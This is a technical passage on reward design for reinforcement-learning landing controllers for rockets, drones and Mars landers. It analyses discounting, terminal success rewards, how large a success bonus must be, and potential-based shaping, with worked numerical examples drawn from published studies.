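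In other cases discounting helps. In Chowdhury and Joshi's final training stage, the penalty for hovering is about 0.04 per decision. Over the maximum of 3,200 decisions this adds up to 128, more than the worst possible crash penalty of 51, so without discounting an immediate crash would score better than hovering to the end. With discounting, the total hovering penalty is at most 8, less than the mildest crash penalty of 15.

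The obvious remedy is a discount factor closer to 1. At 0.999, the weight on a reward 1,000 steps away is 0.37 instead of 0.007. But learning becomes harder. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.999 hurt every algorithm tested. Those tasks never end, so the harm may be smaller for a landing, which does. One reason learning becomes harder is that a higher factor can make value estimates much noisier, especially if the data cover the possible situations poorly, as *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) notes for treatment policies learned from existing data.

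Gaudet and colleagues had already found in 2018 that the landing bonus worked best with a high discount factor and the step rewards with a lower one, so they used two. With a single factor, adding the bonus made the results worse. Generalized advantage estimation, a common method for making policy updates less noisy, did not work with two factors, so they had to give it up.

### A reward for landing a drone on a vessel

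Much can depend on when an episode ends, as in a recent reward for landing at sea. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Informed Landing Window Planning for UAV Landing on USV*, trained a drone in simulation to land on an uncrewed boat in high seas. The policy receives a one-second forecast of the deck's tilt and commands a vertical speed of up to 0.8 m/s. The reward at each step adds five terms, for descent speed, touchdown quality, the forecast, smooth commands and safety. When the episode ends, the drone receives another 5,000 for a successful landing or loses 2,000 otherwise.

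The touchdown term is

$$R_{td} = 1000\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\dot h^2}{0.405}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\theta^2}{0.01}\right)$$

whenever the drone is at most 0.5 m above the deck and at most 0.25 m to the side of the target. (The paper prints the first variable with a hat instead of a dot, but the constant 0.405 matches the speed factor in *WaveLander*, the earlier design on which this work builds.) A drone hovering just above a level deck meets these conditions and earns the full 1,000. *WaveLander* multiplies its touchdown term by an indicator that is 1 on contact and 0 before. The newer formula has no such indicator. As published, it pays the term on every step that the drone spends in this zone.

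Whether this is a fault depends on what ends the episode, which the paper does not specify. It also gives no time limit and no definition of a successful landing. If the episode ends when the drone enters the zone, the drone can collect the term only once and gains nothing by hovering. If the episode ends only on contact or at a time limit, hovering can earn more than landing.

In that case, five steps of hovering over a level deck earn as much as the 5,000 for success, and six earn more. If the drone hovers until time runs out and loses 2,000, it needs eight steps to earn more than it would by landing. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the thresholds are still six and eight steps. If the policy acts every 0.1 seconds, the interval at which it receives forecasts, eight steps take less than a second.

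The drone can also hover first and land later, collecting both rewards. Postponing a landing by one step reduces the value of the 5,000 landing reward by 1 percent, or 50, but adds up to 1,000 for hovering. With tilt measured in radians, as in *WaveLander*, waiting adds more reward than it loses whenever the deck is tilted by less than about 10°. The other terms do little to prevent this, because the target descent speed falls to nearly zero close to the deck, so hovering there incurs almost no penalty, and there is no time penalty.

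The ventilation study also gave a final reward at every step, for days that a patient spends off the ventilator. Its designers recognised that this normally favours long episodes, but they considered it safe because that reward falls to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length. They did not give the survival reward at every step, because it does not fall in this way. The boat's touchdown term does not fall over time either.

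Li, Zhou and colleagues show four segments of flight by the trained policy. The drone descends while the deck is favourable, and slows, hovers or briefly climbs when the forecast predicts a large tilt. In one segment it starts to climb at 4 seconds, a second before the deck tilts sharply. At 17 to 18 seconds the deck is nearly level, but the drone's vertical speed stays close to zero before it approaches the contact height. Episodes start 2 m up, and descending from there at full speed would take 2.5 seconds. Li, Zhou and colleagues interpret the pauses as good timing, which is plausible, but a policy that hovered to collect the touchdown term could look much the same. They report no success rate or landing times. Counting the steps spent in the zone before each contact would show which explanation is right.

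An indicator for contact would remove the incentive to hover. In *WaveLander*, if contact ends the episode, postponing a perfect landing by one step reduces the reward by 5 points (0.5 percent of 1,000) and can add at most 4.5 for vertical progress, so landing sooner earns slightly more.

The faults in all these examples come from the particular rewards used. A larger bonus puts descents A and B in the right order, and a reward given only for a successful touchdown can express the condition exactly, apart from discounting. There is little direct evidence of how often such faults spoil a trained landing policy, since the clearest experiments on episode length come from other tasks. Jiang and colleagues warn that policies exploit step rewards, and their own policy did poorly when they rewarded it for following reference trajectories. But they attribute that failure to the policy's inability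 to adapt to new starting states and disturbances, so their comparison does not test whether policies exploit step rewards.

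## Paying only at touchdown

If a lander receives no reward until the episode ends, it gains nothing by hovering or by meeting the limits one after another. The simplest reward of this kind is 1 for a touchdown within all the limits and 0 for any other ending. Without discounting, this reward gives the highest expected return to the policy that lands successfully most often. But a policy must succeed at least once before it can learn anything, and an untrained policy almost never succeeds.

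### From a sum to a probability

Let S equal 1 if the episode ends in a touchdown that meets the touchdown condition, and 0 if it ends in any other way. The reward is 0 on every step before the last and S on the last. With γ = 1,

$$G = 0 + 0 + \dots + 0 + S = S, \qquad \mathbb{E}[G] = 1 \cdot P(S = 1) + 0 \cdot P(S = 0) = P(S = 1).$$

The expected return is the probability of success. This probability averages over everything that varies between training episodes, including the starting state and the wind, so a policy can score 0.99 and still fail every time from one rare starting state. It also depends on the random actions the policy tries during training, and the same policy will usually succeed more often with this randomness switched off.

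The proof requires touchdown to end the episode. If the simulation continued, a lander that touched down gently, hopped and touched down gently again would receive a total reward of 2, and the return would be the number of good contacts instead of good landings.

If every success earns a reward of a and every failure earns b, the expected return is b + (a − b)p, where p is the probability of success. As long as a is larger than b, policies rank in the same order as they do with rewards of 1 and 0. In the boat-landing reward of Li, Zhou and colleagues, the final term is 5,000 or −2,000, so that term alone has an expected value of 7,000p − 2,000.

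When different failures earn different rewards, expected return can rank policies differently than success rate does. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a crash −1 and a timeout 0. A policy that succeeds 60 percent of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.2. One that succeeds 30 percent of the time and otherwise runs out of time has an expected return of 0.3. The second policy has the higher return despite succeeding half as often, and an engineer may have good reason to prefer it.

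### Landing before a deadline

Some landings also have a time limit, for example because the battery is running down. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) extends the proof to this case. In a reach-avoid problem, a system must enter a target set before entering an avoid set, here within a fixed time. For a lander, the target set contains touchdowns within the limits, and the avoid set contains all other touchdowns and events such as tipping over.

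The probability of success does not look like a sum of rewards. With A for the target set, B for the avoid set, $X_k$ for the state at step k and N for the last step before the deadline, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{0 \le k \le N} \; \mathbf{1}[X_k \in A] \prod_{j=0}^{k} \mathbf{1}[X_j \notin B]\right],$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if the system has stayed out of the avoid set up to step k. The maximum is 1 if the system is in the target set on any such step.

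Hoshino and Nakahira turn this expression into a sum by changing the simulated system. The state freezes as soon as it enters either set, and it gains one more variable, the time remaining. The reward is 1 on the step when the time runs out if the state is in the target set, and 0 otherwise. Because the state freezes, it can be in the target set at the deadline only if it got there without entering the avoid set first. The sum is therefore 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so its expected value is the probability of success.

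The state needs to include the remaining time because two landers at the same height and speed have different chances of success if one has 30 seconds left and the other has 2. Without this input, the policy could not speed up the descent when time is short.

In practice the software can end the episode when the state enters either set and give the reward immediately, which produces the same total if γ = 1. A landing simulator must still classify the state at contact, because the mathematical result covers membership in the sets only at sampled times. Hsu and colleagues considered discounted sums unsuitable for requirements about what must happen during a run. An undiscounted sum can express at least the requirement of success at touchdown exactly, provided the state includes a clock.

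The value function also becomes a probability of success, so a value of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of success from that state. A learned value function only approximates this probability. Hoshino and Nakahira trained a simulated car to reach a controlled drift, then compared the learned values with success rates from repeated simulations. The mean squared error was between 0.059 and 0.066, depending on the training method, or a typical error of about 25 percentage points. Many of the test states were far from the car's usual paths, and some methods had smaller errors near those paths. Even so, engineers should measure the success rate by running episodes instead of reading it off the value function.

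### What discounting changes

With a discount factor below 1, the expected return of the success-only reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T} \mid \text{success}\big],$$

where T is the number of steps before touchdown. This is the same as the probability of success in a world where every step carries a 1 − γ chance that the episode is void. A longer flight then looks riskier even if it is not.

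Discounting affects the ranking of two policies only through the difference between their flight times. In the earlier example, a descent that succeeds 61 percent of the time outranks a fully reliable one that takes 100 steps longer, and the ranking would be the same if the flights took 200 and 300 steps. Discounting therefore distorts the ranking less for a rocket that has to brake almost continuously than for a drone that can wait above the deck.

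Giving the reward at the deadline instead of at touchdown removes the advantage that discounting gives earlier landings, because every success is then discounted by the same factor. A designer can get the same effect without prolonging the episode by giving a reward of $\gamma^n$ for a success with n steps left. With γ = 0.995 and a deadline at step 1,200, a landing at step 900 receives 0.222 and one at step 1,000 receives 0.367. Discounted back to the start, both are worth 0.0024. The ranking of policies then depends only on their probability of success, but learning is no easier because the discounted reward is still very small at the early steps.

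### Why an untrained policy learns nothing

The LandSpace rocket of Jiang and colleagues illustrates how unlikely an untrained policy is to land successfully by chance. Suppose the policy's errors at touchdown were independent and spread evenly over about the same ranges as at the start. In each of the two horizontal directions, the rocket would be within the position limit one time in 100 and within the speed limit one time in 50. It would be within the descent speed limit one time in 300. It would meet all five limits together about once in 7.5 billion episodes, before counting tilt, rotation and fuel. The simulator takes five hours to run 100 million steps, and each episode takes many steps.

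Until the first success, every return is zero and the value function correctly predicts zero. No action is better or worse than predicted, so the update has no direction to move the policy. Gaudet and Linares concluded that their Mars lander would never receive a success-only reward within a realistic number of episodes, even though it moved without rotating.

Hoshino and Nakahira had the same difficulty with the drifting car. Training from the full range of starting states was ineffective because most episodes ended before the car reached the target. So they started the car close to the target for the first million updates and then widened the range.

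### Training a rocket with a terminal reward

Jiang and colleagues gave reward only at the end of the episode and found other ways to make learning possible. They required the reward to be zero at every step before the last, because intermediate rewards change the task and a policy may exploit them. They also required the terminal reward never to be negative, because otherwise, with discounting, a policy could increase its return by delaying a failure.

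*SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan et al., 2026), a study of spacecraft docking, contains a proof that supports the first rule. Suppose a vehicle earns a reward of R on every step it spends just outside the goal, and entering the goal ends the episode with no reward. Staying outside forever is worth R/(1 − γ), and entering at any time is worth less. A success bonus makes entering the better choice only if it exceeds R/(1 − γ), which is 200 times the step reward at γ = 0.995. If R = 0, any positive bonus is enough.

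The first rule also forbids penalties at each step for burning fuel or steering jerkily. Jiang and colleagues made fuel part of the touchdown condition, through the limit on final mass. To make steering smooth, they had the policy choose changes in the controls rather than the controls themselves, and added a term for the size of these changes to the function that training optimises. Although this term is outside the reward, the policy is still trained to balance smoothness against success.

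**Ending hopeless descents.** An episode stops with zero reward once the rocket is too low to brake in time. The rocket can slow down at about 40 m/s² on three engines and at about 8 m/s² on one, and it switches to one engine at 60 m/s. At a descent speed v above 60 m/s, the height it needs is

$$y_{\min} = \frac{v^2 - 60^2}{2 \cdot 40} + \frac{60^2}{2 \cdot 8} .$$

At 300 m/s this distance is 1,080 m plus 225 m, or 1,305 m, so a rocket that starts at 2,000 m can wait at most 2.3 seconds before braking fully. At 350 m/s it can wait only 0.8 seconds.

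With a success-only reward, this rule doesn't change any returns, because the episodes it ends would have earned zero anyway. It saves simulation time and makes the failure come sooner after the mistake that caused it. But if the estimated braking power is too low, the rule also stops descents that could have ended in a successful landing.

The published formula needs a correction near the ground. Below 60 m/s, the required height is v²/16, the distance needed to stop completely, but the rocket is allowed to touch down at up to 1 m/s. Stopping from 1 m/s takes 6 cm, so a rocket about to make a permitted landing would drop below the required height just before contact and earn nothing. Since the trained rocket did land successfully, the software probably makes an exception near the ground or checks the rule less often. Replacing v² with v² − 1 would allow every permitted speed. Landings faster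 than 1 m/s would still earn nothing, so a designer who wants to give some reward for near misses should subtract the square of a higher speed, such as 3 m/s.

Jiang and colleagues used the conventional controller that came with LandSpace's simulator as a guide. It follows reference trajectories and lands successfully 8 percent of the time. In each training episode, the guide flies the first part of the descent and the policy flies the rest. If the policy takes over just before touchdown, it has few decisions to make and a much better chance of earning a reward.

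The length of the guide's part is random, between zero and an upper limit. The limit starts at 18, presumably in seconds, since a descent with the latest possible braking takes about 16 seconds. After each update in which the recent success rate is at least 30 percent, the limit falls by 1/1,500 of its initial value. It therefore takes at least 1,500 updates, or 30 million steps of experience, to reach zero. From then on, the policy flies every descent from the real starting states. The guide changes only where the policy practises, and the reward stays the same throughout.

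The method builds on jump-start reinforcement learning, which had two earlier versions. One shortens the guide's part in stages, but each stage can put the policy in states it has never seen, and a learner that discards old data may lose what it learned earlier. The other draws the length of the guide's part at random but never lowers the upper limit, so the policy gets too little practice at flying the whole descent. Jiang and colleagues combined the random length with a falling limit, so the practice states change only gradually.

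The guide fails 92 percent of the time, so if it flies for too long, the policy may receive a rocket that it cannot save. If the guide flies too briefly, the policy faces nearly the whole problem alone. Choosing the length at random gives the policy a mix of long and short guide flights. After the first round of training, Jiang and colleagues used the trained policy as the guide for a second round, in which they also required smooth steering.

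They compared four ways of training, with three runs of each. All used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

| Training method | Reward | Who flies first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Terminal only | The policy | Failed to learn |
| Trajectory tracking | For following the conventional controller's trajectories | The policy | Poor performance |
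| Earlier jump start | Terminal only | The guide, up to a fixed limit | Improved at first, then levelled off |
| New jump start | Terminal only | The guide, up to a limit that falls to zero | High success rate in all three runs |

The paper's main result is a rise in success from 8 percent with the conventional controller (not plain PPO) to 97 percent with the policy from the second round. That policy was tested from a million starting states.

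Three of the methods used the same reward and algorithm, so the comparison is good evidence for the falling limit. It is weaker evidence for the two reward rules, because the only step reward tested was for following a controller that usually fails.

The terminal reward in these experiments gave partial credit for failed landings, with more for smaller errors, but plain PPO still learned nothing. One possible reason is the rule that stops hopeless descents. An untrained policy would nearly always brake too late, so if the rule also applied to plain PPO, nearly every episode would end before touchdown, when partial credit is given.

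### Paying for near misses

With E for the worst normalised error at touchdown, the reward of Jiang and colleagues is

$$r_T = \max\big(3.5 - \log(1 + 0.1\,E),\; 0\big),$$

using the natural logarithm. An episode that ends without a landing earns zero.

| Worst normalised error E | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Success | 3.500 |
| 1 | Success, exactly at the limit | 3.405 |
| 1.2 | Failure | 3.387 |
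| 10 | Failure | 2.807 |
| 100 | Failure | 1.102 |
| 321 or more | Failure | 0 |

A policy's reward rises as it improves from E = 100 to E = 10, long before it makes a successful landing. The logarithm has some slope over this whole range and is steepest near the target. A quadratic reward is flat at the target, and also flat for all large errors if a floor keeps it from going negative.

Because the formula uses the worst error, a small error in one quantity cannot make up for a large error in another, and every successful landing earns more than every failed one. But the average over many episodes can rank two policies wrongly. A policy that always lands at E = 1.2 never succeeds, yet it averages 3.387. A policy that lands perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise earns nothing, for instance because it runs out of fuel, averages only 0.95 × 3.5 = 3.325. It would have to land perfectly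 at least 96.8 percent of the time to average more than the policy that always fails.

This is because reaching the ground with an error near the limit earns about 3.4, while a perfect landing earns less than 0.1 more than one exactly at the limit. A policy therefore loses more reward by not landing than it gains by landing within the limits. Jiang and colleagues report that most of their final policy's failures were close to the limits. A weak incentive to land within the limits would produce this pattern, but so would a hard task.

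### How large the success bonus must be

A success bonus B, added to the graded reward, can correct the ranking. Write the return as G = BS + g, where S is again 1 for a success and g contains all the other rewards in the episode. Suppose the highest and lowest possible values of g differ by at most R. If policy 1 succeeds more often than policy 2 by at least δ, then

$$\mathbb{E}_1[G] - \mathbb{E}_2[G] = B\,(p_1 - p_2) + \mathbb{E}_1[g] - \mathbb{E}_2[g] \;\ge\; B\delta - R .$$

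Policy 1 is certain to have the higher expected return if Bδ > R.

For the reward above, R is 3.5. A bonus of more than 70 guarantees the right order for policies whose success rates differ by at least 5 percentage points, and a difference of 1 point requires a bonus of more than 350 for the same guarantee. The inequality covers the worst case, in which the more reliable policy always gets the lowest graded reward and the less reliable one always gets the highest. In the example with 95 percent success, a bonus of 0.07 would be enough.

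A large bonus need not mask the graded reward for near misses when that reward is most useful, which is before the first success. Until then, BS is zero in every episode, so only the graded reward distinguishes one landing from another. Once successes are common, the bonus dominates.

If a penalty has no upper limit, R is infinite and no bonus can guarantee the right order. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a rocket-landing controller with a bonus of 200 and a weight of 20 on the touchdown error. If the penalty is proportional to the error, an error of 10 units cancels the bonus. Capping the error at 5 units would limit this penalty to 100. Ignoring the step penalties for fuel and for breaking limits in flight, the bonus would then guarantee the right order for success rates more than 50 percentage points apart.

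Chowdhury and Joshi's terminal reward is bounded. It gives 40 to 55 points for a good landing and −51 to −15 for a failed one, which is equivalent to a bonus of 91 for a good landing plus a graded term between −51 and −15. R is therefore 36, and the guarantee covers only differences in success rate above 40 percentage points. Their reward for approaching the pad adds about 90 points in a typical successful flight and nothing in one that gets no closer. Including it raises R to about 126, which is more than the bonus, so the guarantee no longer covers any difference in success rate.

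Nevertheless, they report success in 99.98 percent of 100,000 simulated landings in still air. A reward can fail the inequality and still produce a good policy, because good landings usually also earn high step rewards. Satisfying the inequality also doesn't ensure that training will find the better policy.

Another option is to grade only the successful landings. Shankar and colleagues give a touchdown bonus only if speed, position and attitude are all within bounds at first contact, and the bonus grows the further inside the bounds the drone lands. If a success earns between B and B + R and every failure earns zero, the more reliable policy is certain to rank higher when Bδ > p₂R, where p₂ is the other policy's success rate and δ is the difference between the two rates. This requires a smaller B than grading every landing, especially while success rates are low, and a policy that never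 succeeds earns nothing. But the bonus no longer distinguishes a near miss from a bad crash. Shankar and colleagues use other rewards during the descent to guide the drone toward a good landing.

### Learning from success alone since 2025

Recent experiments in related tasks confirm that a yes-or-no reward is rarely enough by itself. Arora and colleagues trained a small vehicle floating on air bearings to dock to within 10 mm. Their method learns a second value function from a signal that indicates whether the vehicle is currently within the docking tolerances. When this signal was yes or no and the main reward came only at the end of the episode, the vehicle never entered the docking zone. With the same main reward but a signal that rose smoothly near the dock, the vehicle spent at least a tenth of its time in the zone in 49 percent of episodes.

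A graded terminal reward worked much better. With this reward and the yes-or-no success signal, the vehicle spent 75 percent of its time in the docking zone, compared with 74 percent when it received rewards throughout the approach. This result doesn't test terminal reward alone, because the success signal is available on every step. But in a small hardware test, plain PPO trained with the same graded reward and no success signal reached the required position and angle in all four runs.

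Plain PPO may have succeeded at docking but not at landing the LandSpace rocket because the docking vehicle starts at rest, at a random distance between 1 cm and 4 m from the dock. Some episodes therefore begin almost at the goal, much as they do when a guide has flown most of the way. The docking vehicle also has no ground to hit if it brakes late.

Standard algorithms can fail completely on robot tasks where success is rare. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), two widely used algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic, never succeeded at an unlocking task, while the paper's own method succeeded 88 percent of the time. That method trains a population of policies and scores each attempt by how close it comes to meeting a formal statement of the task. On one of the paper's drone tasks, it was the only method to succeed more than 1 percent of the time.

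Guides remain useful, and they need not be conventional controllers. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses a large pretrained robot model to suggest actions early in training. Plain PPO often failed with simplified, infrequent rewards, while the guided policies learned faster and often kept improving after the guide was switched off. The timing of the handover can matter a lot. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) examined a schedule that shortens the guide's part only when the policy beats its previous best result by a set margin, and found that performance can be sensitive to that margin. Jiang and colleagues use a fixed success rate instead, but someone still has to choose that rate.

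Once a policy succeeds occasionally, its past episodes can provide more frequent feedback. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a classifier to distinguish successful from unsuccessful episodes, then rewards the policy at each step for behaving as it did in the successful ones. The paper proves that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged and reports faster learning on simulated and real robot arms. The method improves policies that already partly work, so a lander would still need another way to make its first successful landings.

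Most recent landing studies combine a touchdown bonus with rewards during the descent. In the quadcopter landing task of *VisFly-Lab* (2026), a continuous reward trains the vehicle to slow down and descend, and the yes-or-no reward only confirms the touchdown.

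## Adding rewards during the descent

A policy that has never landed successfully can still learn from rewards for moving closer to the pad, slowing down or staying upright. These *shaping rewards* are added to the reward for the task itself, and they can teach a policy the wrong behavior. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts a well-known case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded progress in a bicycle-riding task, and the program learned to ride in circles and collect that reward instead of reaching the goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a form of shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Several landing studies still report good landings with other forms, which lack this guarantee.

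### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

A step to a better state earns a reward, and a step back brings a penalty of about the same size. If γ = 1, these rewards and penalties add up to zero around any closed loop, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles.

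To see what shaping adds to a whole episode, number the rewards from 0 to T as before and write $s_{T+1}$ for the state in which the episode ends. The discounted sum is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0) .$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The starting term, −Φ(s₀), is the same for every policy that starts from that state, so it cannot affect their ranking. The final term can change the ranking because it depends on how the episode ended.

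For this reason the potential must be zero in every terminal state. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credit this rule to a 2017 paper by Grześ. Under the rule, the shaped return of every episode from s₀ is its original return minus Φ(s₀), so all policies keep their order. The rule applies to landings, crashes, and episodes cut off by a time limit.

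Suppose γ = 1 and a lander passes through states with potentials of −10, −6 and −3. It then touches down either well, in a state with potential −2, or badly, in a state with potential −5.

| Final potential | First step | Second step | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (good landing) | +4 | +3 | +1 | 8 |
| −5 (bad landing) | +4 | +3 | −2 | 5 |
| Set to 0 (either landing) | +4 | +3 | +3 | 10 |

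In the first two rows, the shaping reward depends on how good the landing is. In the last row, both landings receive 10, and only the true terminal reward distinguishes them.

Keeping the final potential is equivalent to following the rule and adding $\gamma\,\Phi(s_{T+1})$ as a graded terminal reward. A designer may want this reward because it gives credit for near misses, but the success bonus must then satisfy the earlier inequality for bonus size so that it outweighs the grading. If the final potentials are negative and γ is below 1, they also act like a crash penalty, which a policy can reduce by prolonging the flight.

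LunarLander, a two-dimensional practice task for learning algorithms, gives 100 points for landing and −100 for crashing. Suppose a designer adds potential differences to these two rewards and keeps the final potential. With γ = 1, a crash can outscore a landing from the same start only if its final potential is more than 200 points higher. If final potentials vary by at most 100 points, every landing beats every crash. Even so, the inequality guarantees the right order only for policies whose success rates differ by more than 50 percentage points. With the final potential at zero, the shaping drops out of the comparison altogether. (LunarLander is an easy task in another respect. Gaudet and colleagues point out that its starting positions spread over only three times the width of the landing site.)

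The guarantee preserves whatever behaviour scores best under the original reward, even if that reward is faulty. If hovering gives a higher total reward than landing before shaping, it still does afterwards. The guarantee also does not mean that training will be faster.

### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. For a success-only reward with γ = 1, this is the highest achievable probability of success from each state. If a late braking manoeuvre lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the policy receives a shaped reward of −0.3 immediately instead of getting feedback only at touchdown. The expected shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for every worse action.

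Nobody knows this function in advance, and Müller and Kudenko show that even a perfect potential can fail to help. They trained a program to cross a 25 by 25 grid, using the best policy's value function as the potential. The program learned Q-values, which estimate the return after taking a particular action in a particular state. Training converged quickly when these estimates all started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they all started at −1 or at 1.

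The starting estimates matter because the program compares each action's result with its current estimate. If the estimates start at 1, every action does worse than its estimate at first, so the program has to try them all, possibly several times. If they start at −1, a poor action can still do better than its estimate, and the program may keep repeating it.

The same comparison limits how large a potential should be. Müller and Kudenko conclude that potentials should lie between zero and the success reward when the reward is zero until success and estimates start at zero. The potentials in the table break this rule. With the final potential at zero, a crash earns +3 on its last step, and an untrained policy crashes nearly every time. Adding 11 to each potential before touchdown gives 1, 5 and 8. If success earns 10, the last step then gives +2 for a good landing and −8 for a crash. The difference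 is still 10, so the best policy is the same.

Discounting causes a further problem. At a potential of −10 with γ = 0.99, a lander that stays where it is earns 0.1 per step, and it can even retreat slightly without losing reward. Hovering there forever would earn 10 in total, exactly as much as the shaping adds to a landing from the same state, so the guarantee holds. But the policy meets the rewards for standing still first. Positive potentials have the opposite fault: at a potential of 8, staying still costs 0.08 per step, and so does an improvement that is too small. In both cases the distortion grows with the size of the potential. It is therefore worst far from the pad for negative potentials and close to the pad for positive ones. (Müller and Kudenko's text has this the other way round, but their inequality for positive potentials gives this order.)

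They propose two remedies. The first is a potential that grows exponentially, so that each level exceeds the last by enough to outweigh the discount. The second shifts the potential of every non-terminal state by b/(γ − 1), which adds b to the reward of every step before the last. A suitable b cancels a constant step reward that would otherwise mislead the program early on. In Mountain Car, a standard task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, each step subtracts 1 point. Programs solved it reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies.

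The shift has a drawback for landing. Because the terminal potential must stay at zero, the last step adds extra reward however the episode ends, even in a crash. With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, this bonus is 100 points. In some of the grid experiments, a smaller bonus of this kind kept the program returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode. Nearly all of a lander's first episodes end in crashes, so it could learn to keep crashing. It is uncertain how far these results apply to landing, because they come from programs that learn Q-values, whereas PPO evaluates actions against a value function that it keeps updating.

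Preserving the best policy can also slow learning. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with extremely rare rewards. Agents in such games are often given a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Forbes and colleagues compared this bonus with three versions modified to keep the best policy unchanged, and none did better than the plain bonus.

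One of these methods adds the bonuses as they arise and subtracts them all on the last step. With discounting, the deduction has to grow with the delay. At γ = 0.995, cancelling a 1-point bonus from 1,000 steps earlier takes a deduction of about 150 points, which may be one reason the method struggled. Forbes and colleagues' own method adjusts a bonus only where the learned values indicate that it would change which action is best, and it outperformed the plain bonus. Exploration bonuses in a game are very different from a hand-written potential for a lander, but the experiment shows that a guarantee about the best policy does not ensure that training will find it.

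Designers should also take precautions when changing a potential during training. The classical proof assumes a fixed potential. Later work extended it to potentials that vary over time, but Bahrpeyma finds little theory on how a changing reward interacts with learned value estimates or stored experience.

### A target velocity for a Mars lander

In 2018, Gaudet and colleagues first tried several potentials for their Mars lander, "with no success", then switched to a shaping reward without the theory's guarantee. At each step, it penalises the difference between the lander's velocity and a target velocity. They took the idea from hawks and cheetahs, which intercept prey by keeping it at a constant angle in their field of view. For a target that doesn't move, this means heading straight for it.

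A lander must also slow down, so the target speed falls as the lander approaches:

$$\mathbf{v}_{target} = -v_0\,\frac{\hat{\mathbf{r}}}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{r}}\rVert}\left(1 - e^{-t_{go}/\tau}\right), \qquad t_{go} = \frac{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{r}}\rVert}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert} .$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed at the start of the descent, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the position relative to an aim point 15 m above the landing site, and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the velocity relative to a descent at 2 m/s. The magnitude of $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ divided by that of $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ gives $t_{go}$, an estimate of the time remaining, and τ is 20 seconds. From a starting speed of 90 m/s, the target speed is 78 m/s with 40 seconds to go, 35 m/s with 10 seconds to go and 8.6 m/s with 2 seconds to go. Below 15 m, the target velocity has no sideways component, the desired arrival speed is 1 m/s and τ is 100 seconds.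 The target specifies only velocity, but a vertical approach also encourages the lander to stay level and stop rotating.

The formula also penalizes hovering. A stationary lander has a long time to go, so its target speed is high. At 100 m above the aim point, the target would be about 83 m/s, and the lander would lose 0.83 points for each step it hovered.

The other parts of the reward are a penalty for thrust, a constant 0.01 per step and the success bonus of 10. If the lander tips past about 79°, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. From about 56°, a growing penalty warns of this limit. (In the published formula for that penalty, a minus sign and a negative weight cancel, which would turn it into a reward for tipping, so anyone copying it should correct the sign.)

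The table uses the weights to compare these parts over the earlier 60-second descent, which has 300 steps. It leaves out discounting and measures thrust in units of one engine's maximum, the scaling that Gaudet and colleagues use for the policy's actions.

| Part of the reward | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the target velocity | Average error of 2 m/s | −6 |
| Thrust | 291 kg of fuel, the average in tests | −32 |
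| Constant reward | Paid on all 300 steps | +3 |
| Success bonus | Landing within all limits | +10 |
| Sum | | −25 |

Diving into the ground to save fuel scores worse than the good landing, even though the bonus is smaller than the thrust penalty. A vertical dive from 2,400 m, starting at 80 m/s with all engines at minimum thrust, takes about 24 seconds. It loses only 5 points for thrust but 77 for moving much faster than the target, and ends at about −80. Even without its bonus, the good landing would score about 45 points higher. The tracking penalty is the main reason for the difference in these comparisons.

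Close to the ground, the bonus matters more than the tracking penalty. Touching down at 3 m/s instead of 1 m/s adds about 0.02 to the tracking penalty on the last step and forfeits the 10-point bonus. At these weights, the bonus is worth as much as 91 kg of fuel. If thrust were measured relative to all four engines together, the thrust penalty would fall to 8 points and the bonus would be worth four times as much fuel.

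The bonus made results worse until Gaudet and colleagues gave it its own discount factor. If that factor were 0.995 and the factor for everything else were 0.95, the bonus would keep 37 percent of its value at 200 steps before touchdown, while step rewards more than a few seconds ahead would hardly count. The policy could then respond to the distant landing without relying on noisy predictions of every penalty on the way. However, the relative weight of fuel and success changes during the flight, so the policy no longer maximises one consistent return.

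After 300,000 training episodes, they tested the policy in 10,000 simulated descents. The highest descent speed at touchdown was 1.32 m/s (the limit on total speed was 2 m/s), and pitch and roll stayed below 0.06 radians (3.4°). The largest sideways miss was 5.2 m, so at least one landing fell outside the 5 m limit. They report the range of each quantity but no joint success rate. The ranges suggest that failures were rare.

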